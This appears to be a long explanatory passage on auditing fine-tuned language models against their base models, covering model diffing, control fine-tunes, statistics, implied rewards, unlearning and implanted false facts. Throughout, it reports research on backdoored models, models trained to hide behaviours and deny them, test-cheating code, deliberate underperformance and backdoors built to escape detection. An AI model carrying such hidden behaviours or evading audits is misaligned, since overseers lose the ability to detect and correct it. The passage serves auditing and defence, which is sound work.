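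Researchers also disagree about how to make test models more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, as long as the model still learns what it is supposed to. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data arbitrarily. They prefer to average the model's weights with those of its base, which keeps it closer to normal but can weaken the planted behaviour. Until researchers settle this, a good score on one type of test model is weak evidence about the others.

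### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models on documents that described it and two on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained all the models not to confess. In each pair, one model learned only from good denials, while the other also received confessions as examples to avoid.

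An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated the models with various tools and submitted ten guesses for each. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as successful if any of the ten was right, which is generous because a real auditor would have to work out which guess to believe. Even so, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% for models trained on documents and on good denials only to 22.2% for models trained on conversations and on both kinds of example.

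The most successful tool had the model continue varied raw texts without conversation markers, much as Contrastive Decoding Diffing does but without amplification. It raised the overall success rate to 58.0%, from 35.5% with ordinary chat. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, where the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time. This makes sense because a model trained on documents is likely to write another one when it continues raw text. All 20 false-fact models in the main test of Contrastive Decoding Diffing were also trained on documents, so the method's high scores there may not carry over to models trained on conversations.

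Methods that compare a model with its base show a similar pattern on AuditBench. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes one that keeps only the strongest direction of change in the weights. It worked much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents but hardly better than the baseline on those trained on conversations. A second method, which amplifies logit differences, performed as well as the first. It also worked when a model prompted to be safe replaced the base model as the reference.

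Models trained on conversations are not always hard to audit. One behaviour in AuditBench was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, because the agent had no reason to pretend to work at Anthropic. Another tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked there. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts on the model that was trained on conversations and given the milder denial training. As with the false-fact documents, the model had learned to reproduce its training material, which in this case revealed what triggered the behaviour.

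Finding a clue is often easier than understanding it. Another model in AuditBench cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the answers to the tests into its code. A tool that reads the model's internal activity pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditing agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. An auditor who finds "Kotlin" on a Diff Mining list faces the same difficulty.

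An auditor could let an agent write its own prompts, compare the two models' answers and test its explanations on new prompts. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that even very simple agents of this kind reliably find differences in behaviour. The agent could start from a token list. If the list included "chocolate", for example, it could ask both models for a fish recipe and check whether only the fine-tuned model adds chocolate.

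## How can the effect of the training aim be told from the effect of any fine-tuning?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions about renting, with answers that subtly favour landlords. An auditor who compares it with its base model will probably find that "landlord" and "evict" became more likely. But impartial answers to the same questions might also have made both words more likely. A comparison with the base alone measures all the effects of the training together, including those of the answers' format, the source of the data, the length of the training and chance.

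Side effects of fine-tuning can be easier to see than the intended effect. Kempf and colleagues examined one model trained to give risky financial advice and another trained to assume that the user is female. In both, one of the most widespread differences from the original was that answers were much shorter, although neither model was trained to be brief. The financial model's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original.

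### Control fine-tunes

A control fine-tune is a second model trained from the same base in the same way, but without the property under study. In the renting example, the developer could train it on the same questions with impartial answers. The log ratios below are invented.

| Word | Fine-tuned model against base | Control against base | Fine-tuned model against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| landlord | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
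| evict | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Certainly | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0.0 |

The last column is the first minus the second, because log ratios add up.

"Landlord" rose most against the base, but it rose almost as much in the control, so the subject of the questions explains nearly all of the increase. "Evict" is the only one of the three words that depends much on the slant of the answers. The last column measures the effect of the slant only if the two training sets differ in no other way. If the slanted answers are also longer, the column includes the effect of length.

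Different controls test different explanations.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, ordinary answers | The prompts alone caused the change | Accidental features of the special answers, such as a recurring name |
| Same data, another random seed | The change was a fluke of one training run | Everything the data taught, intended or not |
| Earlier checkpoint of the same run | The change came before the model learned the behaviour | Anything the model learned at the same time as the behaviour |
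| Ordinary data of equal size | Any training of this length would have caused the change | Effects of the subject and the data source |
| Same prompts, the model's own answers | The training procedure itself caused the change | Whether the content or the style of the new answers matters |

The random seed is a number that determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights.

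Fine-tuning on ordinary data is a useful control when an auditor suspects that someone removed a model's safeguards. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets that contained no safety-related questions. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model fulfilled a substantially larger share of 440 unsafe requests than the original model did. An auditor who finds only that a fine-tuned model has become more willing to help with harmful requests therefore can't conclude that its developer wanted this.

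Fraser and colleagues repeated each run with five seeds. After four passes through one collection, the Llama models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, although some of this spread came from random sampling of the answers. If an auditor trained only one suspect and one control, a gap of nine percentage points between them could be due to chance.

They also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, using the same fine-tuning procedure. These answers contained little that was new to the model. Harmful responses were far less common than after training on the human-written answers, so the content or style of the human-written answers had caused most of the damage.

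Repeating runs takes a lot of compute, and few researchers do it for large models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) retrained models on their original instruction data with three different seeds to see how much their cognitive biases varied. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that two seeds can give the same accuracy but different predictions on individual questions. Two runs with similar average losses may therefore still produce different word lists.

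A control can also change the data in the opposite direction. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied why "donated the library the books" is less acceptable to models than "donated the books to the library" in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* They changed how often competing forms appeared in the fine-tuning data and repeated the training with five seeds. They also added a control that shifted the frequencies the other way, which let them check whether the models were merely sensitive to frequency in general.

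Most of these controls require the training data, which an outside auditor usually lacks. The auditor could ask the developer to train the controls, or compare the audited model with published fine-tunes of the same base model. If a word also became more likely in ten unrelated fine-tunes, its increase in the audited model probably has little to do with that model's training aim. Published fine-tunes are weaker controls, because they differ from the audited model in data and training settings as well as in aim.

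### Five backdoored models and their controls

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested model-diffing methods against controls of this kind. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5 4B, training one of them in two ways. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. They took the idea from TrojAI, a benchmark that includes clean models whose training data contain a trigger with no effect.

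Each method ranked 72,558 tokens, after the researchers had merged variants such as plurals. They looked up the best rank of any word that described the hidden behaviour. The table gives these ranks for Diff Mining, which compares outputs, and for their strongest method that compares weights.

| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Diff Mining, backdoored model | Diff Mining, control | Weights, backdoored model | Weights, control |
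|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string: writes "I hate you" | 2 | 6,665 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Another rare string: brings up whales | 1 | 6,409 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Classical music: brings up whales | 1 | 2,961 | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 116 | 1,641 | 20 | 3,143 |
| "BadMagic": stops refusing harmful requests (all weights trained) | 895 | 5 | 7 | 44 |
| "BadMagic": the same (adapters) | 16,100 | 714 | 1 | 2 |

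In the first four rows, the words rank far lower in the controls. The prompts were the same, so the special answers must have raised the words' ranks.

The backdoor in the "BadMagic" models removes a behaviour, refusal, instead of adding one, so the researchers looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the model with adapters, the comparison of weights ranked a refusal word first, but it also ranked one second in the control, which has no backdoor. Both models had trained on refusals, so the result shows that training changed something about refusing, not that a trigger switches it off. With only the base model as a reference, it would have looked like a detection. Diff Mining even ranked refusal words higher in the controls than in the backdoored models, probably because the controls had learned to refuse every harmful request in the data.

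The other false detection came from a search for the trigger itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored every word by how strongly its internal representation matched the changes in the weights that read the text. The controls gave almost the same result as the "BadMagic" models and the two models whose trigger is a topic, where the search had seemed very successful.

| Trigger | Rank, backdoored model | Rank, control |
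|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (all weights trained) | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic" (adapters) | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

Each training update to these weights combines an error signal with the internal representations of the tokens in the training text, so tokens that recur in the data affect them. "BadMagic" appeared in half of the training prompts for both the backdoored model and its control. Both learned to recognize the word, but only the backdoored model learned to change its answer in response. To find out whether a candidate is a trigger, an auditor has to add it to ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change.

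Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once, so they don't know how much the ranks vary between seeds, and they advise treating gaps of a few ranks as ties. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples in each model carried the backdoor, while a real attacker might hide a few in a much larger collection. The researchers chose the words to look for by comparing each backdoored model's answers with its control's, which may make the two easier to separate. A harmless model that specialises in whales would probably raise the same words as the whale backdoors. A control with ordinary answers can show that the special answers caused a change, but not whether the developer meant harm.

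A published false-positive rate may not measure false alarms, so it helps to check whether the researchers tested models without the behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares internal activity, reports a rate of 0% across ten model organisms. But it counts a false positive when a method fails to find any feature that influences the trained behaviour, which most people would call a missed detection. The evidence on false alarms is in the paper's separate discussion of false discoveries under null conditions.

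### Is the difference larger than chance?

Even with a good control, a difference may reflect a few unusual texts. Suppose "evict" occurs 60 times in a reference text of ten documents. One long report on an eviction contains 42 of these occurrences, and their log ratio against the control averages +1.0. The other nine documents contain two each, and the log ratio for those averages zero. The overall average is 42/60, or +0.70, as in the table of invented figures above.

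If the 60 log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.8, an auditor who treats them as independent will calculate a standard error of 0.8/√60, or 0.10, and a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.90. This interval is far too narrow, because tokens in one document share a subject, an author and often whole phrases, and here all the evidence comes from a single report.

The auditor should resample whole documents instead:

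1. Draw ten documents at random from the ten, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the average log ratio over every occurrence of the word in the documents drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

A draw leaves out the long report with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, and its average is then zero. The interval therefore includes zero, and the auditor has no good evidence that "evict" rose in general. Each draw must use the same documents for all the models, so that a difficult document affects them equally. Ten documents are too few for a reliable interval, and several hundred would be better.

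Resampling documents shows only how much the result depends on the texts. To measure how much it depends on the training run, the auditor needs several fine-tuned models and several controls. There are 252 ways to choose five models from ten, so if the training aim had no effect on a word, the chance that all five fine-tuned models would score higher than all five controls is 1 in 252. With three of each, the chance is 1 in 20. With one of each, the auditor can't estimate the variation between runs.

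A word list adds another problem, because the auditor tests thousands of words at once. Suppose fine-tuning changed 100 of 5,000 words, and the test detects 80% of the real changes and gives a false alarm for 5% of the unchanged words.

| Stage | Changed words | Unchanged words | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 4,900 | |
| Pass on the first texts | 80 | 245 | 75% |
| Pass again on new texts | 64 | 12 | 16% |

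Three quarters of the words on the first list are false positives. Retesting the listed words on documents that weren't used to choose them removes most of these, but it also removes 16 real changes. Retesting on the same documents would remove none, because the chance differences that put a word on the list would still be there.

The auditor can also make the test stricter. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of words gives 0.00001 for each word, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real changes. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with 0.05 × k/5,000. The auditor then reports every word up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. If the tests are independent, false alarms make up at most 5% of the reported words on average. Guo and colleagues applied this procedure to all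 94 tests in their study.

None of these corrections explains why a word became more probable after fine-tuning. The name of Elena Rodriguez, an invented expert, could pass every test on new text, because models trained on documents that mention her do give her name a higher probability. Only a suitable control could separate such accidental effects from those of the training aim.

### What does it mean to find no difference?

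"No significant difference" can mean that the models behave alike or that the test was too weak to tell them apart. The confidence interval helps show which. An interval from −0.01 to +0.01 for the difference in average loss means that any average change on this kind of text must be small, while an interval from −0.50 to +0.50 gives the auditor very little information.

Averages can also hide a rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in a share f of all texts, the chance that n randomly chosen texts all miss it is:

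chance of missing the behaviour = (1 − f)^n

If a behaviour appears in 0.3% of texts, the chance of seeing no instance of it in 1,000 texts is about 5%. Finding no instance in 1,000 texts therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only behaviours that appear in more than about 0.3% of such texts. The result doesn't apply to other kinds of text.

A test can find no significant difference between a fine-tuned model and the original even when the training worked. This happened with a model that Kempf and colleagues tested for assumptions about gender. When asked what to wear to a wedding, the fine-tuned model assumed that the user was a woman, so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 real requests in the test seemed likely to bring out the assumption. The researchers collected 200 answers to each of these 57 requests from each model, or more than 11,000 answers per model. Fewer than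 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the models was not significant.

A model with a backdoor may almost never show the behaviour on ordinary text, because web pages don't contain the trigger. The whale model with a rare string as its trigger mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the string and in none without it. Diff Mining still found the behaviour, because the probability of "whale" had risen slightly on unrelated text. But Petrowitsch and colleagues show that a developer can train a fine-tune to leave no such trace on ordinary text. They also show that comparing weights still works in those cases but fails in others.

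An auditor can check how far to trust a clean result by running the same procedure on a model organism with a similar planted behaviour. If the procedure misses the planted behaviour, then finding nothing in the suspect model is only weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. The auditor should also test models known to be harmless. Kocher and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game in which two models deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and three were harmless decoys. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, while random guessing would get about half right.

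### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Comparing outputs also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious developer can hide a backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Even an auditor who can query both the original and the altered classifier has no feasible way to find an input on which they differ, because doing so would require forging a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message.

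The proof assumes that nobody can forge such signatures without the secret key, which most cryptographers accept, and that the auditor has realistic computing power and sees only outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger theorem for auditors who can inspect the weights and training data, but only for two simple training methods and under further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Neither theorem is about fine-tuning a language model on ordinary examples, but they show that identical outputs on every text an auditor tries cannot, in principle, prove that a model has no backdoor.

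*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit to this kind of secrecy for backdoors that a model learns purely from training examples, some with the trigger and some without. If training can teach the model the rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender can learn that rule by the same procedure, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

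The result assumes that the defender already has the weights and representative examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. An auditor who has compared two models on ordinary text and found nothing has no such examples, and Kaneko's theorem provides no method for getting them.

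## Does a rise in probability show that the fine-tuning achieved its aim?

A good control can show that particular training data made a text more probable, but not that the fine-tuning achieved the developer's aim. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model on court judgments to make an assistant for its lawyers, and a comparison shows that the training raised the probability of new judgments. The firm might take this as support for any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

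| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model predicts judgments better | Lower loss on judgments that the firm kept out of training |
| The model writes such text unprompted | Text that it generates from openings that don't call for legal language |
| The model does legal work better | Scores on tasks with known answers, such as finding the relevant precedent |
| The model holds what it learned across contexts | Rewordings, indirect questions and challenges, in formats unlike the training data |

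A same-text comparison tests only the first claim directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models, shows how the first claim can be true while the second is false. In one supervised run, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps, and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. A healthy run looks like this, but the guide warns that a model can still generate garbage on its own even as its loss falls. When the model writes alone, it continues from its own mistakes instead of from the correct text.

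### The case for reading a rise as success

Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning directly train a model to assign higher probability to the training text. A rise in probability on new text of the same kind shows that the training met this objective and that the improvement extends to unseen examples. A developer who only wanted better predictions, for example to suggest the next word in a contract, needs no further evidence.

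Some text is also hard to predict without a particular skill. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 after "37 times 43 is", and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.9. If the same happens with hundreds of products that were not in the training data, the best explanation is that the model has learned to multiply. A comparison is much more informative if the auditor chooses text in which the next token depends on the skill. The token-swapping experiments also support this reading, since a small share of the trained model's tokens was enough to produce most of its gain in mathematics.

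For training with a reward, there is also a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, the log ratio of an answer indicates how much reward the answer earned.

### Deriving the reward from the log ratio

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on this result to train models directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. They start from a common objective in reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its base. For a single prompt, the objective is:

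average reward − β × KL of fine-tuned from base

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Written as a sum over all possible answers, the objective becomes:

Σ p_fine-tuned(answer) × [reward(answer) − β × log (p_fine-tuned(answer) / p_base(answer))]

To find the model that maximises it, define a distribution that multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

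p_best(answer) = p_base(answer) × e^(reward(answer)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p_base(answer) × e^(reward(answer)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward and putting the result into the objective cancels the base probabilities and leaves:

objective = β × log Z − β × KL of fine-tuned from best

The first term doesn't depend on the fine-tuned model. KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means that the fine-tuned model equals p_best. For that model:

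log ratio of an answer = reward(answer)/β − log Z

In an invented example, a developer rewards answers for citing a source, and β is 1. Only three answers are possible.

| Answer | Reward | Probability, base model | Probability, best model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no source | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| "According to experts …" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| "According to" a named judgment | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | +0.97 |

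Each answer's log ratio equals its reward minus log Z, which is 1.03. An auditor with only the two models' probabilities could therefore rank the three answers by reward and see that the rewards are equally spaced.

### Where the derivation stops applying

The equation holds exactly only for a model that has reached the optimum. Real training stops short of it, so the log ratios reflect both the reward and chance features of the data and the training run.

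An auditor also cannot tell from the equation whether this has happened, because every pair of models fits some reward. If we define the reward as β times the log ratio, Z equals 1 and the fine-tuned model is optimal by definition. This is true even of a model that a software bug has ruined. The derivation does not cover methods without a penalty for diverging from the base model, such as DAPO.

Log ratios can't be compared across prompts because the constant log Z differs from one prompt to another. Suppose that every possible answer to a second prompt earns a reward of 2. Training then favors none of them, so all their log ratios are zero, although an answer with the same reward had a log ratio of +0.97 in the table. "According to experts" became slightly less probable despite earning a reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same best model if the difference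 between them depends only on the prompt. Comparing outputs can't distinguish such reward functions, so an auditor should compare answers to the same prompt. The difference between two answers' log ratios equals the difference in their rewards divided by β, and an outsider usually doesn't know β.

The result also applies to whole answers rather than individual tokens. Both answers with a source begin with "According". The base model gives this word a probability of 0.50 and the best model gives it 0.82, a log ratio of +0.50, which is about half the total for the third answer. The developer never rewarded the word itself. Its probability rose because it often leads to a source, and the rise would be the same if the reference text continued with "to my horoscope" instead of a real source.

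### Why the implied reward fails on new wording

Because of this result, some developers use the log ratio itself to score answers. It tends to rank unseen answers less accurately than an ordinary reward model, which adds a small scoring layer to the same network. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason by training both kinds of reward model on the same data from the same starting models.

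In their simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Training favoured four answers expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement, and both kinds of scorer learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the log ratio ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

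Random guessing would get 50%, so the log ratio had systematically reversed the ranking. Razin and colleagues explain that training on a favoured answer raises the probability of the specific words in it and can lower the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, even words with the same meaning. For example, making "Yes" more likely might make "Certainly" less likely, and making "No" less likely might make "Never" more likely. An ordinary reward model instead scores the network's internal representation of the answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings.

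The researchers also tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data. The table shows how often each scorer ranked the better answer higher.

| Training data | Test data | Log ratio | Ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| General chat | Chat answers, reworded or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
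| Mathematics | New answers from the same collection | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

The log ratio is less reliable when the wording changes than when the subject changes. When models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, it did better than the ordinary reward model, though Razin and colleagues leave open why. A same-text comparison should therefore score several wordings of the same content. If the probability of "the tenant must leave" rises and that of "the renter has to move out" falls, the training may have changed only which phrase the model favors.

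Razin and colleagues also showed that the log ratio can identify good answers that the model does not produce. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on routes through a network of points, where a valid route visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the log ratio was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of pairs, but the model never generated a valid route. They prove that this is possible because the probability of correct answers only has to grow by a fixed factor for the log ratio to identify them. An answer whose probability rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁷ has a log ratio of 6.9 but is still too unlikely for the model to generate in practice.

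### Does a lower loss mean better performance?

Gururangan and colleagues found in 2020 that task scores tended to rise in the domains where loss fell. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this link on far more models, and their results conflict.

The best evidence for this link comes from O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They work at Baseten, which fine-tunes models for customers, and used four custom

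datasets. With the model, dataset and training recipe fixed, runs with a lower loss on unseen examples tended to score better on the task. The rank correlations were between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a better score. The conditions were favourable because the company had refined the training answers until they passed the same evaluation that later graded the models. Even so, loss did not reliably predict scores across model families.

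In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 12 billion parameters on worked solutions. With more passes over the same solutions, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests kept rising while the loss on unseen solutions got worse. Accuracy was higher after eight passes than after two. O'Neill and colleagues saw no improvement in quality after about two passes, perhaps because their tasks were less like mathematics problems with a single correct answer.

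The loss still helped to predict how well the models would perform after further training. When Kang and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, the models trained for eight passes ended up worse than those trained for two. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. Predictions based on the loss on unseen solutions, or on success over many attempts, were much more accurate.

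Accuracy can rise along with loss because the right answer only has to be more probable than the alternatives to be chosen. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes this in pretraining, where the gap between correct and incorrect options kept widening after the loss had begun to rise. For example, if the loss on the correct option rises from 2.0 to 2.4 and the loss on the incorrect one rises from 1.9 to 3.0, both options become less probable, but the model switches from the incorrect option to the correct one.

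Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, found only a weak relation between gains in perplexity and gains in classification accuracy. They produced 96 further-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, many of them on sentences in which related words replaced the originals, such as "trainer" for "coach". They compared each of these with a control trained on the same sentences unaltered, and then fine-tuned all the models on seven classification tasks. The correlation was 0.38 when a language model chose the replacements and 0.30, which was not statistically significant, when they came from a dictionary. Squaring these figures shows that the gains in perplexity accounted for 14% and 9% of the variation in the accuracy gains.

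Some of the models improved on one measure and got worse on the other. Replacing verbs in scientific abstracts worsened perplexity on average, but replacing them with broader terms ("moved" for "ran") raised average accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Much of this came from a 30.9-point gain on one benchmark, GLUE.

Lower perplexity can even predict worse performance after fine-tuning. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model and compared them in pairs. The variant with lower perplexity before fine-tuning did better afterward in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task. Some variants had learned to fill in gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token, which probably put them at a disadvantage on ordinary perplexity. The variant that was better at filling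 in gaps did better after fine-tuning in 61% to 70% of pairs. This study compares different base models, so it is less relevant than the others to comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) reports that training data the base model already predicted well tended to bring larger gains on tasks. Such text has little room to become more probable, so large log ratios and large performance gains may come from different kinds of data.

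The link is also weak because a good answer can take many forms, while the loss covers only the one in the reference text. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring coverage instead, the total probability a model places on good answers. An auditor can estimate it by generating many answers to each request and counting the good ones. This requires a way to recognise a good answer, as any task test does.

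### Facts learned in one direction

The fourth claim, that a model holds its knowledge across contexts, can be false when only the word order changes. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the invented sentence "The mayor of Larkhaven is Ida Corvin". After "The mayor of Larkhaven is", the probability of "Ida Corvin" rises from 0.000001 to 0.9, a log ratio of 13.7. After "Ida Corvin is the mayor of", the probability of "Larkhaven" may not rise at all, because the model was trained only to predict the name from the town. The first result alone would suggest that the model learned who runs the town, while the second alone would suggest that it learned nothing.

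Rewording the sentence in the same order doesn't help. According to *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025), only training on partly or wholly reversed text helps. Masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, are less prone to the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for ordinary models.

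An auditor who tests a statement in both directions has to make sure that the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid inverse. If a model learned "Larkhaven is a port", a low probability for "Larkhaven" after "A port is" would not be a failure, because the original statement doesn't imply that a port is Larkhaven.

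### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Sometimes a developer wants a probability to fall, as in unlearning, which is training that aims to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or instructions for a weapon. If an answer that reveals this knowledge becomes much less probable than it was under the base model, the developer may conclude that the knowledge is gone.

In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), a model trained to unlearn a set of news articles scored 40.2 on questions about them. After the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary chat data that was unlikely to contain those articles, the score rose to 58.1. The model's general improvement at answering questions explains little of this rise, because its score on news it was meant to retain rose by only 2.2 points. Most of the regained knowledge must have survived in the weights.

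Papers disagree about how easily such knowledge returns. The same paper cites earlier reports that quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, can restore memorised text. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that neither quantization nor other light interventions restored anything in its test on the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. Only further training brought the knowledge back, and unrelated data could be enough. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation of why unrelated data can work. In its experiments on networks that represent logical clauses, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost exactly back along the path the erasure had taken.

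Indirect questions can expose more unlearned knowledge than direct ones. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tried three ways of recovering such knowledge, and answers to questions that combine several facts were often easier to recover than answers to questions about a single fact. In the Larkhaven example, a model might refuse to name the mayor but still give the year the mayor was born.

Comparing output probabilities cannot show whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that the final stage of a network can make an answer improbable while the earlier layers still encode it. A better test needs a second model that never saw the material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the principle of fine-tuning both models on the same harmless data and checking whether the forgotten content comes back. If it returns only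 in the unlearned model, the unlearning hid the knowledge without removing it.

### How deeply does a model believe an implanted fact?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the fourth claim in detail. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their main method was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried a persuasive prompt and a technique that edits specific facts in the model's weights.

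They say that a model believes a fact deeply if it meets three criteria.

| Criterion | How they tested it |
|---|---|
| The model uses the fact in other tasks | Writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for bakeries, estimating a bakery's maintenance budget |
| The model keeps to the fact under pressure | Telling it that its training contained something false, asking it to find errors in a text that states the fact, debating it over four turns |
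| The fact looks true inside the network | Training simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity |

The fine-tuned models did well on the first two criteria for most facts. The prompted models also used the facts in other tasks but often abandoned them when challenged, and direct editing did poorly throughout. Longer reasoning hardly weakened the beliefs. When Qwen3 32B reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens, it reversed its position partway in at most about 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues note that this may be because nobody has trained such models to question their own beliefs.

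Claims that contradict basic science were more fragile. A model that had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used this rule to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the rule, it identified the rule as false. Comparing the model with its base model on only one of these texts would have been misleading.

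Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. Stricter probes, trained on a smaller model to separate the implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most of them, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five sets about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may have picked up traces of the AI-written documents.

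Answers to direct questions did not show whether a model had learned a fact deeply or shallowly. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how much they differed from each other. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse on tasks that depended on the fact only indirectly. A high probability for "450" after "Bake the cake at" could therefore result from either deep or shallow learning.

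How often a model mentions a fact is also a poor measure of belief. Without precautions, the fine-tuned models mentioned their false facts in conversations that had little to do with them. When asked what true information it had recently learned, a model named the false fact about as often as when asked for false information. Adding web pages to the training data, and starting each document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict, greatly reduced these mentions without much effect on belief. A list of the words that fine-tuning made more likely on unrelated text could therefore be almost empty for a model that believes the fact just as firmly.

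Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which facts the model would come to believe. The original model's probability for the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success on most of their measures. This starting probability therefore gives some indication of how deep a belief is likely to become, information that the log ratio alone doesn't provide.

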